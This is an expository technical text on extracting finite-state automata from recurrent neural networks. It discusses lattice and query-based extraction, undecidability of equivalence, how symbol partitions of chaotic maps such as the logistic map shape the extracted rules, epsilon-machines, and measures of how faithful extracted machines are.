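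Once the machine is deterministic, the procedure can stop. Each region then has only one successor per symbol, so the machine follows the network on every string. No later stage can split a region, because a split requires two points in the region to go to different regions on the same symbol. If the network's language isn't regular, the machines grow without bound.

A computer can't carry out these splits on a continuum, so Blair and Pollack replace the state space with a lattice of points and send each point to the lattice point nearest its true successor. Because this always produces a finite machine, they compare the results on lattices of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If the largest machine has the same size on both lattices, the network is probably regular. If the size is much larger on the finer one, it probably isn't.

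They tried this on networks with two recurrent units, trained on the Tomita languages, which are seven small benchmark languages over 0 and 1. The table gives the number of machine states on each lattice, and its last column gives the number of states in the smallest automata Tomita found by exhaustive search. An epoch is one pass through the training strings.

| Language | Training epochs | 200 × 200 | 500 × 500 | Tomita's automaton |
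|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All of these networks classified their training strings correctly, so success on the data did not guarantee a finite automaton. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 epochs. For language 4 the change came between epochs 371 and 372, when the weights moved by only 0.004 but the largest machine on the finer lattice fell from 2,564 states to 4.

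The machine extracted from the network for language 5 shrank from 21 states to 7 on the finer lattice, so some of the complexity at 200 × 200 came from rounding. The network's states also formed no obvious clusters, so a method based on clusters might have missed the automaton. Agreement between two lattices can also be misleading if both are too coarse. Blair and Pollack describe the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

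Growth need not mean chaos, since the machine also grows without limit for the counting languages that Wiles and colleagues discuss. The rate of growth hints at which case applies. The number of regions doubles with each round of splitting for the logistic map at a = 4, but rises roughly in proportion to the number of rounds for a language that only requires counting. The amount of computation is a more serious limit. A lattice with 500 points per unit has 250,000 points for two units and about 10²⁷ for ten, and Blair and Pollack do not claim that their method is efficient in higher dimensions.

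### Extraction by queries

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) avoids the lattice by using L*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown DFA. L* uses two kinds of query. To answer a membership query, the extractor runs the network to check whether a particular string belongs to the language. Once the answers determine a complete automaton, L* constructs the smallest one that fits them. To answer an equivalence query, the extractor must then establish whether this automaton is correct and, if it isn't, find a string on which it fails.

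Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed DFA with a second, rough automaton, which they build from a partition of the network's states that starts as a single region. When the two automata disagree on a string, the extractor runs the network on it to see which is right. If the proposed DFA is wrong, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the extractor splits one of its regions with a classifier and starts the comparison again. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the proposed DFA and the network classify differently, and every state of the final DFA reflects a difference in how the network classifies strings.

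The method found the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds, using networks with 100 hidden units per layer. In 36 of 54 runs with networks trained on random regular languages, the extracted automaton matched the target language exactly. One run stopped too early, with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network, so the end of the search doesn't prove that the extracted automaton is equivalent to the network.

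If no finite automaton exists, the search can go on indefinitely. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings with balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can recognise at every nesting depth. Each proposed DFA was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The search reached depth 8 within its 400-second limit, while random testing for counterexamples reached only 2 or 3. The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

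Extraction went worse for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but extraction soon revealed that it accepted "25.net" as an address. After 178 seconds L* produced a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned. With longer time limits, some extractions produced more than 30,000 states. A chaotic network whose output depends on the chaos would cause the same kind of growth, but so would a network that had generalised badly, and we can't tell from a time-out which of the two caused it.

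### No general test for equivalence

Better search can't always remove this uncertainty. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that assign a weight to every string, as a language model assigns probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network assigns the same weights as a probabilistic DFA, even when the network has only one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged).

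The proof compares a one-state automaton with a network that simulates a Turing machine. The network gives every string the same weight as the automaton does unless the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that decides equivalence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two models either, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent. Equivalence can be checked on strings up to a given length, but this problem is EXP-hard, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the input, where the length limit is written in binary.

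The outlook is better for networks that assign strings probabilities adding up to 1. Suppose we want to know whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the network and a probabilistic automaton. We can list strings one by one until their total probability exceeds 1 − c under both models. Every remaining string then has a probability below c in each, so none can differ by more than c. This procedure always ends, but it may take an extremely long time. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that the question is NP-hard when string length is limited, so no efficient algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. They argue that this also applies to LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used recurrent designs, and to networks with finite precision.

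These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may still be easy to compare with an automaton, as the Tomita networks were. The undecidability proof also assumes unlimited precision, but a network stored on a computer has finitely many states.

### Are trained networks chaotic in use?

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaotic behaviour in simple recurrent networks or LSTMs during training on practical tasks such as text generation. That makes extraction more promising for such networks, though three of Blair and Pollack's seven small networks never settled into a finite automaton.

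Networks that perform well on long sequences may tend to be close to chaos. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024) cite earlier work showing that networks near the transition between stability and instability have memories that fade slowly, which also helps training signals travel back through many steps. When memory fades slowly, extraction requires a long input window and possibly a very large automaton, even if the exponent is slightly negative.

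Networks constrained to contract can still be useful, and Kozachkov reports in a doctoral thesis that they achieve high performance on tasks such as classifying images from a sequence of pixels. In *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025) derive weight constraints for a broad family of continuous-time models, including recurrent networks and neural oscillators. An engineer who wants to extract rules later could impose such constraints from the start, but the network would then be unable to do tasks that require permanent memory.

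Many state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent model, have a similar constraint built in. In a common design, each layer multiplies every component of its old state by a factor smaller than 1 in size and adds a term that depends on the input. Two copies of a layer that start in different states therefore converge when they receive the same inputs. In a stack of these layers, the lower layers converge first, which makes the inputs to the upper layers converge, and then the upper layers do too. A positive Lyapunov exponent is impossible in this design as long as the inputs are fixed, though factors close to 1 still allow very long memories. The guarantee no longer holds when the model generates text and each output becomes the next input, because a small difference in state can change one word and give the two copies different inputs from then on.

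## How the choice of symbols changes the rules

An extracted machine describes a sequence of symbols, so its rules depend on both the network and how the observer turned the network's states into symbols. Kolen and Pollack called this the observers' paradox. They argued that a physical system has no fixed level of computational complexity, because a small change in how the observer divides its states can change which class of formal language the symbol sequences belong to.

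### The rotating point

Their example is a point that moves round a circle at constant speed. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the point is on the right half and l if it is on the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's, and Kolen calls each run of r's and the run of l's after it a sentence. If the point advances 0.15 of a turn between observations, each run has three or four symbols, and the possible sentences are rrrlll, rrrllll and rrrrlll. Any single speed gives at most three different sentences, and the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence differ by at most one.

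Kolen then collects the sentences from a population of points with different speeds. This collection contains runs of every length, and a machine that checks a sentence has to compare the number of l's with the number of r's. No finite automaton can do that for every length, as with the a's and b's in the previous section. A stack is enough to make the comparison, because the machine can add an item for each r and remove one for each l, so the language is context-free.

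If the observer divides the same circle into three regions, r, c and l, each speed gives up to seven sentences, again with run lengths that differ by at most one. A stack can match two counts, but it has used up its record of the r's by the time the l's arrive. The motion is the same as before, but the language is now context-sensitive, the next class up.

This is limited evidence about a single network, because the rotating point isn't chaotic and the two languages come from the whole family of speeds. Any one point produces at most three or seven different sentences, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list. The observer also chooses the interval between observations. Only the fraction of a turn completed in that interval matters, so one point observed at many intervals would give the same collection of sentences as many points with different speeds. A recurrent network has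 its own time step, which removes that choice, and in some networks the units divide the state space into regions.

The logistic map is a better test because it is a single chaotic system with a fixed time step. The rules extracted from it still change with the choice of symbols.

### Codes that identify an orbit

A partition is generating if different orbits always produce different symbol sequences, so the whole sequence identifies the orbit. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (Li and Lan, 2026) describes this as the theoretical ideal of symbolic dynamics, the study of dynamical systems through symbols. Decimal notation is a familiar example, and *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions* (Adler, 1996) presents symbolic dynamics as a generalisation of it. We can start with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly multiply by ten and drop the whole-number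 part. If we record which tenth of the interval each value falls in, including the first, we get the digits of the starting number.

The left/right code is generating for the logistic map at a = 4, since any two different values eventually give different symbols. We can also calculate the starting value from the symbols. The logistic map becomes the tent map when we write it in the variable θ. The tent map's graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0. Georgia Tech's *Chaos Course* (2016) relates the tent map's symbols to the binary digits of its starting value. The right half of the map reverses the order of the points, so the nth digit is 1 if the first n symbols contain an odd number of R's, and 0 otherwise. The orbit from 0.3 begins LRRRLLLRLRL, which gives the binary number 0.01011110011. These eleven digits place θ between 0.3687 and 0.3691, and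 so x between 0.2995 and 0.3002.

For the chaotic logistic map, the entropy rate of the left/right symbols equals the Lyapunov exponent. *Recurrence Plots for Symbolic Sequences* (Faure and Lesne, 2010) used this equality to test a method that estimates entropy from how often words recur. With 2,000 symbols at a = 3.6532, the method gave 0.26 nats, which matched the exponent. At a = 3.9422, the estimate was 0.51 and the exponent was 0.57.

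In a Markov partition, the map stretches each region, without folding it, over a union of whole regions. On an interval, this means every boundary point maps to a boundary point and the fold lies on a boundary. The possible next regions depend only on the current one, so a finite table of permitted moves between regions determines which words can occur.

The left/right regions at a = 4 form a Markov partition because the map sends each of their boundaries to another boundary or to itself: 0.5 goes to 1, 1 goes to 0, and 0 stays at 0. For most other chaotic values of a, the orbit of 0.5 never repeats, so making the partition Markov would require adding infinitely many boundaries. The left/right code is still generating at these values, but no finite table of moves between its regions gives exactly the words that occur.

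### One map, two machines

The choice of code matters even at a = 4, where a finite table exists. The following calculation compares the left/right code with the rise/fall code.

Again, with the left/right code, a one-state machine that emits L or R with equal probability matches all the word statistics. Its entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol.

Under the rise/fall code, we write + if the next value is higher than the current one and − if it is lower. The value rises when 4x(1−x) is greater than x, that is, when x is below 0.75. The orbit from 0.3 gives + − + − + + + − + −. No orbit can contain two consecutive falls, because the map sends every value above 0.75 to a value below 0.75.

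The probabilities come from the map's invariant distribution, which gives the share of time a typical orbit spends in each part of the interval. In the variable θ this distribution is uniform, so the share of time spent in an interval equals its length. The value x = 0.75 corresponds to θ = 2/3, so a typical orbit rises two thirds of the time and falls one third of the time.

| Present θ | Present move | Next θ | Next move |
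|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | rise | 0 to 2/3 | rise |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | rise | 2/3 to 1 | fall |
| 2/3 to 1 | fall | 0 to 2/3 | rise |

The first two rows cover intervals of equal length, so after a rise the next move is a rise or a fall with probability ½ each. After a fall the next move is always a rise. Earlier moves add no information, because the map stretches θ evenly. If θ is spread evenly over the range for the current move, it is also spread evenly over the range for the next move, whichever that is.

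A machine with two states, "after a rise" and "after a fall", therefore assigns the exact probability to every word. It is the machine with states A and B from the first section, with rises replacing 0s and falls replacing 1s, so its entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol.

The missing third of a bit comes from pairs of values that the rise/fall code can't distinguish. For example, 0.4 and 0.6 both rise to 0.96, and their orbits are identical from then on. The same happens to x and 1−x whenever x is between 0.25 and 0.75. An orbit is in this range one third of the time, and each time the code doesn't record which of two equally likely values it had.

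A low entropy rate is not evidence that a code is good. The two-state machine contains a definite rule that is true of the map, while the one-state machine is equivalent to a coin flip. But the two-state machine's symbols are more predictable only because its code leaves out part of what is unpredictable in the map.

The rise/fall code is the simplest case of an ordinal pattern, which ranks successive values by size. Three values can be ordered in six ways, but only five occur at a = 4, because two falls in a row are impossible. Longer patterns recover some of the lost information. For example, the orbits from 0.4 and 0.6 both continue with 0.96, 0.154, 0.520. The fourth value is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a pattern of four values distinguishes the two starting points.

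Two codes can also give different machines even when neither loses information. One of Kolen's examples of a deterministic system that looks nondeterministic is the map that doubles x and drops the whole-number part, with the interval divided into three equal regions A, B and C. A leads to A or B, B leads to A or C, and C leads to B or C, each with probability ½, so the exact machine needs three states. If we divided the interval into halves instead, the symbols would be the binary digits of the starting value, and a one-state machine that flips a fair coin would match their statistics. Both codes are generating and both give 1 bit per symbol, so the difference in the number of states comes entirely from where the observer drew the boundaries.

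### Grouping histories by their futures

Once we have fixed a code, the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible has a standard definition. Two histories of symbols belong to the same state if each future word has the same probability after either history. Crutchfield and Young (1990), in *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, call this machine an epsilon-machine and use it to study the logistic map and similar systems. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Computational Mechanics*, call its states causal states and prove that no smaller machine predicts as accurately.

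With the rise/fall code, for example, we would group histories by the distribution of futures that follows them. All histories that end in a fall share one distribution and all that end in a rise share another, so there are two causal states. To work from data, we would have to estimate these distributions from counts and merge histories whose estimates differ by no more than chance would explain.

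Statistical complexity is the entropy of the probability distribution over causal states. It measures how much a predictor has to remember about the past. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) describes it as the amount of information that the process stores. *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) points out that a sequence of independent symbols has one causal state and a sequence that repeats every k steps has k. The table lists the statistical complexity and entropy rate for the examples so far.

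| Sequence | Causal states | Entropy rate (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 4 symbols | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Logistic map, a = 4, left/right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic map, a = 4, rise/fall | 2 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| Doubling map, thirds | 3 | 1 | 1.585 |

The earlier result that every value of x is a separate state assumes that we know x exactly. If we know only the past symbols, the logistic map has a single state. The past n symbols place the value n steps ago in an interval of θ of length 1/2ⁿ, but n doublings have since stretched that interval over the whole range, so the symbols give no information about where the orbit is now. An extractor that can read the network state has information that an observer of the symbols lacks.

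*Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* argues that the causal states are an intrinsic property of a process because they don't change under any one-to-one transformation of the observations. This holds for relabelling, such as writing 0 and 1 for L and R, or measuring x on another scale before any partition. It doesn't cover the choice of partition, because a partition replaces many values with one symbol. Even the two generating codes for the doubling map give different numbers of causal states. Their infinite sequences correspond one to one, but a single symbol in one code doesn't determine the matching symbol in the other.

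### The onset of chaos

The epsilon-machine for the left/right code is smallest where the logistic map is most chaotic. It is infinite at the point where chaos begins.

As a increases past 3, the orbit settles into a cycle of two values, then four from about 3.449, eight from about 3.544, and so on. The doublings get closer together and accumulate at about 3.5699, where chaos begins. Each doubling appears in the symbols only after a has increased a little further. At a = 3.2, both values of the cycle, 0.513 and 0.799, lie to the right of 0.5, so the left/right code gives only R's and one state is enough. At a = 3.5, the code repeats RRLR, which needs four states. Further doublings require eight states, then sixteen.

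At the accumulation point the orbit that starts from the map's highest value gives

RLRRRLRLRLRRRLRR…

This sequence has a simple rule. Take the position of a symbol, counting from 1, and halve it until it is odd. The symbol is R if the number of halvings is even and L if it is odd. Position 6 takes one halving, so its symbol is L, and position 12 takes two, so its symbol is R. The rule determines every symbol and the entropy rate is zero, but a machine that produces the sequence has to keep track of its position in blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so no finite number of states is enough.

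Crutchfield and Young show that no regular or context-free grammar describes the language at this point. They do find finite descriptions at a higher level, including a Lindenmayer system, a grammar that rewrites every symbol in a string at the same time. The sequence above needs only two rules, which replace each R with RL and each L with RR, so that R grows into RL, RLRR, RLRRRLRL and so on. Wolfram had proposed the universal Turing machine as the model for the border between order and chaos. In *The Computational Complexity of Symbolic Dynamics at the Onset of Chaos*, Lakdawala studies this accumulation point in maps with one hump and with two, and argues that the Turing machine is often more powerful than the border requires.

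The number of states in an extracted finite machine is a poor measure of how chaotic the network is. A periodic sequence can need more states than a fully chaotic one, and a network near the onset of chaos may be harder to summarise with a finite machine than one well beyond it. If extraction fails at the onset, a different kind of rule may still give a short and exact description.

### A threshold in the wrong place

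Experimenters often turn measurements into symbols by recording whether each value lies above or below a threshold. In *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) examined what happens when the threshold does not produce a generating partition. Their main example is the tent map, for which the right threshold is θ = ½. For each of 1,024 thresholds, they counted the distinct words in an orbit of about a million points. They also calculated the topological entropy from graphs of the permitted words.

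They found that as the threshold moves away from ½, the entropy falls and rises again, with many flat stretches in between. One might expect a steady fall, because a misplaced threshold gives some pairs of points the same symbols. They compare the curve to a devil's staircase, a continuous function that changes height even though it is flat almost everywhere.

The entropy can rise because words that have disappeared can come back. One of their examples is the word 01110, written here with 0 for values below the threshold and 1 for values above it. With the threshold at 0.375, the orbit 0.36, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88, 0.24 produces this word. If we lower the threshold to 0.3125, the first value is above it, so that orbit produces 11110 instead, and no other orbit produces 01110. If we lower it again to 0.25, the orbit 0.13, 0.26, 0.52, 0.96, 0.08 produces 01110.

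We can work out the entropy for these thresholds by hand, tracking which part of the interval the orbit can occupy after each word. The table also gives the equivalent thresholds for the logistic map at a = 4, where the words and entropies are the same.

| Threshold in θ | Threshold in x | Shortest words that never occur | Topological entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.309 | 010 | 0.811 |
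| 0.3125 | 0.222 | 010 and 01110 | 0.743 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 010 | 0.811 |

The threshold at 0.25 is twice as far from ½ as the one at 0.375 but gives the same words. The rise/fall code is also a misplaced threshold, at θ = 2/3. For any threshold between 2/3 and 3/4, the only forbidden pattern is two high values in a row, so the entropy stays at 0.694 bits. This range is one of the flat stretches.

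Adjusting the threshold in whichever direction raises the topological entropy may therefore fail to find the right one, even though a generating partition gives the highest entropy. A search starting at 0.25 could stop in the wrong place, because moving towards ½ eventually lowers the entropy before raising it. Measurement errors add another problem, since they can raise the estimated entropy, whereas a misplaced threshold lowers it. When Faure and Lesne flipped randomly chosen symbols in logistic-map sequences, the estimated entropy rate went up, and with enough flips it reached the maximum of 1 bit regardless of the map's dynamics.

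Bollt and colleagues conclude that a misplaced threshold severely misrepresents the system, and they warn against drawing conclusions from such symbols without extreme caution. Their warning is right for quantities such as entropy, which are meant to describe the dynamics, but too harsh for individual rules. With the threshold at x = 0.309, it is true that the logistic map never goes from a low value to a high one and straight back to a low one. Someone who cares about that threshold for practical reasons, such as an alarm that goes off there, can use the rule. But it would be a mistake to count the forbidden words and conclude that the map is less chaotic than it is.

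### Why good partitions are hard to find

For a one-dimensional map, the generating partition has its boundaries at the points where the graph turns. In two dimensions, the boundary is a curve. Bollt and colleagues discuss the Hénon map, which sends (x, y) to (1.4 − x² + 0.3y, x) and is a standard example of two-dimensional chaos. According to a conjecture they cite, its boundary zigzags between the points where a contracting direction runs parallel to a stretching one. A straight-line threshold can only approximate this boundary. When they moved such a line to different heights, the entropy again rose and fell. The entropy varied similarly for measurements from the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates.

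It isn't always clear that a suitable partition exists. Li and Lan write that mathematicians have proved the existence of generating partitions only for hyperbolic systems, in which stretching and contracting directions stay clearly separate everywhere. For other systems, and for high-dimensional ones, they call the question open. (Their definition requires every orbit to have its own sequence. If we may ignore a set of orbits with total probability zero, a theorem by Krieger guarantees a finite generating partition for every invertible ergodic system with finite entropy, but it doesn't supply regions that anyone could easily use.)

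The practical methods either study the geometry of the folds or look for boundaries that give different orbits different symbols. Bollt worked on the second approach. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes how he used unstable periodic orbits, cycles that nearby states move away from, to approximate the partition step by step. These cycles make a boundary easy to test, because if two different cycles get the same repeating word, the boundary is in the wrong place.

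For systems that run in continuous time, the analyst must also choose when to record the state. Li and Lan record it each time the trajectory crosses a chosen surface, then look for a partition of that surface. If the surface is in the wrong place, the trajectory may touch it without crossing, or make small loops elsewhere that go unrecorded. The choice matters for continuous-time recurrent networks, where the time step isn't given in advance.

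The grid and clustering methods in the first section do none of this, so their boundaries would follow the folds only by chance, and we should expect them to misplace the partition on a chaotic network. Finer regions reduce the damage. If we divide the tent map's range into eleven equal intervals, only the middle one contains points from both sides of the fold, and an orbit spends 1/11 of its time there. The code then loses at most 1/11 bit per step, compared with 1/3 bit for the rise/fall code. But it uses eleven symbols instead of two, and for a network with many units, the number of regions needed for the same precision grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the chaotic motion fills.

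## Measuring how faithful extracted rules are

A small machine extracted from a chaotic network will usually be only approximately right, no matter how well an observer chooses the symbols. It may match the frequency of every word the network produces but still fail to predict the next few symbols, so no single score describes how accurate it is.

### Fidelity, accuracy and consistency

Following a classification by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, Jacobsson lists four criteria for the quality of extracted rules: fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency is the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules. Comprehensibility depends on how readable the rules are and how many there are.

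At the time of his survey, Jacobsson knew of no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most studies used networks that made few or no errors on their task, and for such networks the two scores barely differ. Suppose every output is either accept or reject. If the network is right on every test string, the rules agree with it exactly when they are right, so fidelity equals accuracy. If the network is right on 80 per cent of strings and the rules on 90 per cent, fidelity can range from 70 per cent, if they are never wrong on the same string, to 90 per cent, if the rules are wrong only where the network is.

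Accuracy and fidelity can differ far more on strings longer than those used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a network on strings of at most 15 symbols to recognise the fourth Tomita language, whose strings never contain 000. After 40 epochs, the network classified test strings of similar length correctly. They then tested it and the extracted automaton on 100,000 of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 200 symbols. The automaton classified all of them correctly and the network only about 1 per cent, so the automaton had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a fidelity of about 1 per cent. It recognises the language better than the network does, but is useless for predicting the network's output on long strings.

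Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) studied the consistency of rule extraction in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They trained four recurrent designs, each from ten random initialisations, on the seven Tomita languages and four languages of correctly nested brackets. (The paper gives the number of networks as 3,600 in one place and 3,200 in another.) They extracted automata by clustering and by L*, the query method that Weiss and colleagues adapted to networks. They measured stability as the standard deviation of the automata's accuracy across the ten initialisations.

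For well-trained networks on the Tomita languages, L* and clustering gave similar accuracy. On the bracket languages, clustering was more stable. For two of the designs, the accuracy of the L* automata varied by 16 to 22 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. L* also produced much larger automata. For some networks trained on the fifth Tomita language, which needs four states, L* returned automata with more than 200 states, while clustering mostly stayed below ten. When Dave and colleagues stopped training at about 85 per cent accuracy, L* failed on some languages, but clustering still gave fairly stable automata.

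Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is a better method than L*, but their results don't show that it is more faithful. L* adds a state only when it finds a difference in how the network classifies strings, so a large automaton may correctly describe a badly trained network. On the sixth Tomita language, the networks' own accuracy varied by 16 to 26 points in three of the four designs, and a faithful extractor should reproduce that variation. Dave and colleagues also extracted five automata per network by clustering and kept the one that did best on a validation set, which favours accuracy. To compare fidelity, they would have had to score each automaton against its own network's answers.

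### Predicting one symbol at a time

For a network that produces a stream of symbols s₁, s₂, …, the simplest measure of fidelity is next-symbol agreement:

agreement = (number of correct predictions among N) / N.

The machine receives the network's actual past before each prediction, so an error at one step does not affect the next. High agreement therefore does not show that the machine would stay accurate if it ran on its own predictions, though low agreement can reveal wrong transitions in states it visits often.

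The score also depends on what the machine receives. We earlier divided the logistic map at a = 4 into four regions, each of which fixes the present left/right symbol and the next one. If we reset the machine to the network's current region before every prediction, it agrees with the network 100 per cent of the time. A machine that can read only past symbols cannot be right more than half the time in the long run.

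To measure tracking time, we match the machine's state to the network's once, then let the machine run on its own. We count the symbols it predicts correctly before its first error and average this count over many starting states. The four-region machine can predict only one future symbol with certainty without being matched again.

Tracking a given number of symbols is harder when the network is more chaotic. We can adjust for this by multiplying the tracking time by λ, the Lyapunov exponent per symbol, which expresses it in units of 1/λ, often called Lyapunov times. The earlier horizons of about 20 steps at λ = ln 2 and 138 steps at λ = 0.1 both come to about 13.8 Lyapunov times. A machine needs 2ⁿ states to guarantee n correct symbols of the left/right code from any starting point, so a short tracking time does not necessarily mean that the extractor did badly. Tracking time also does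 not measure how the machine behaves after its first error.

### Comparing words

If a machine runs alone, we can compare the words it produces with the network's. Let A(n) be the set of words of length n that the network can produce and B(n) the machine's set. Missing words are in A(n) but not B(n), and spurious words are in B(n) but not A(n). Missing words matter most for verification, because the machine rules out behavior that the network can produce. Spurious words cause false alarms. Counting missing or spurious words ignores frequency, so a word that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as one that occurs constantly.

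To include frequencies, let p(w) be the probability that the network produces the word w, and q(w) the machine's probability for it. Two common measures of the difference are

total variation: V(n) = ½ · Σ |p(w) − q(w)|,

Kullback–Leibler divergence: D(n) = Σ p(w) · log₂(p(w)/q(w)),

where the sums run over all words of length n. Total variation lies between 0 and 1 and is the largest possible error in the probability of any set of words. The divergence is in bits and becomes infinite if the machine gives probability 0 to a word that the network produces. Both can be zero for short words and positive for longer ones, so the result holds only for the lengths tested.

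The largest difference for any single word is a worse guide. Marzouk and de la Higuera study this distance, max |p(w) − q(w)|, over strings of all lengths. At a fixed word length it can be small just because each word is rare. For example, suppose we model the rise/fall code at a = 4, in which two falls never occur in a row, with a fair coin. At length 2 the largest difference is 0.25, because the coin gives two falls that probability. At length 10 it is only 0.02, even though only 144 of the 1,024 words of that length can occur and 86 per cent of the words the coin produces are impossible. Total variation rises from 0.25 to 0.86 between the same two lengths.

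Cross-entropy avoids choosing a word length. We let the machine read the network's sequence and average the number of bits by which each symbol surprises it:

C = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ q(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁).

On a long sequence, C is never lower than the sequence's entropy rate h. The difference C − h is the number of extra bits needed per symbol because the machine's probabilities differ from the true ones. For the finite machines considered here, it equals the long-run increase in D(n) per added symbol. Unlike next-symbol agreement, C − h depends on how much probability the machine gives each symbol as well as on which symbol it ranks as most likely. Spurious words affect it only indirectly, since the network never produces them, but any probability the machine gives them is taken from the words that do occur.

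### Entropies, cycles and exponents

Some measures compare the value of a single quantity for the network and the machine. A difference in entropy rate, |h(network) − h(machine)|, shows that one is more predictable than the other. A difference in topological entropy shows that their numbers of possible words grow at different rates. Neither measure depends on which words occur. If we swap rises and falls throughout the two-state machine, both entropies stay the same, but the new machine forbids two rises in a row, which the map often produces.

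An entropy spectrum gives more detail by weighting common and rare words differently:

K(β) = limit, as n grows, of [1/((1−β)·n)] · log₂ Σ p(w)^β.

The sum runs over the words of length n that occur. At β = 0 every word has equal weight and K is the topological entropy. As β approaches 1, K approaches the entropy rate, and large values of β give most weight to the most common words. For the rise/fall sequence, K falls from 0.694 at β = 0 to 0.667 at β = 1 and 0.643 at β = 2, and approaches 0.5 for very large β. A machine could match the entropy rate and still have a differently shaped spectrum. But exchanging rises and falls leaves the spectrum unchanged, so comparing spectra can't replace comparing the words themselves.

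Comparing periodic orbits checks the code as well as the machine. For each length p, we compare the number of p-step cycles in the network and in the machine, then check whether matching cycles have the same symbols. The logistic map at a = 4 has two three-step cycles. One visits 0.188, 0.611 and 0.950, and the other visits 0.117, 0.413 and 0.970. Both rise twice and then fall, so the two-state machine has only one three-step cycle to represent them. Measures based on rise/fall words can't detect this loss, because the coding has already given both cycles the same word. Finding the cycles is hard in a large network.

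A finite-state machine has no Lyapunov exponent because its states can't be arbitrarily close together. We can instead compare its entropy rate with the sum of the network's positive exponents. For the rise/fall machine, the two differ by the 1/3 bit that the code discards. When the extracted rules keep a continuous state, we can compare the exponents directly. Equal exponents mean that nearby states separate equally fast on average in both systems, but their orbits may still visit different states.

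### Five machines for one map

We can calculate most of these scores exactly for the rise/fall code at a = 4. In the two-state machine from the previous section, a rise and a fall are equally likely after a rise, and a fall is always followed by a rise. This machine gives every word its exact probability, so V(n) = D(n) = 0.

We can compare it with four others. The "uneven" machine has the same two states, but after a rise it predicts another rise with probability 0.618. The biased coin predicts a rise with probability 2/3 at every step, and the fair coin does so with probability 1/2. The alternator always predicts a fall after a rise and a rise after a fall.

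| Machine | Three-symbol words missing / spurious | Entropy rate (bits) | Bits lost per symbol | Next-symbol agreement | Mean tracking time after a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | 0 / 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Uneven | 0 / 0 | 0.694 | 0.028 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Biased coin | 0 / 3 | 0.918 | 0.252 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0 / 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Alternator | 3 / 0 | 0 | infinite | 2/3 | 2 |

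For the last two columns, each machine predicts the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability. The fair coin predicts at random. After a rise, the two-state machine assigns equal probability to both symbols, and it predicts a fall.

The two-state machine is always right after a fall and right half the time after a rise. Falls make up one third of the moves, so its agreement is ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔, and no machine that reads only past moves can do better. But the biased coin also scores ⅔ by always predicting a rise, so next-symbol agreement can't distinguish an exact model of the sequence from a model with no memory.

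Let the tracking time T be the average number of symbols predicted correctly after a rise, before the first error. The two-state machine predicts a fall after a rise and is right with probability ½. A rise always follows a fall, so the machine also gets the next symbol right and returns to where it started. This gives T = ½ × (2 + T), so T = 2, or about 1.4 Lyapunov times. If the machine predicted another rise instead, each correct prediction would add only one symbol, so T = ½ × (1 + T) = 1. If it drew its predictions at random from its own probabilities, T would be 1.5. Because the tracking time depends on how the machine turns probabilities into predictions, a study that reports one should state the method used.

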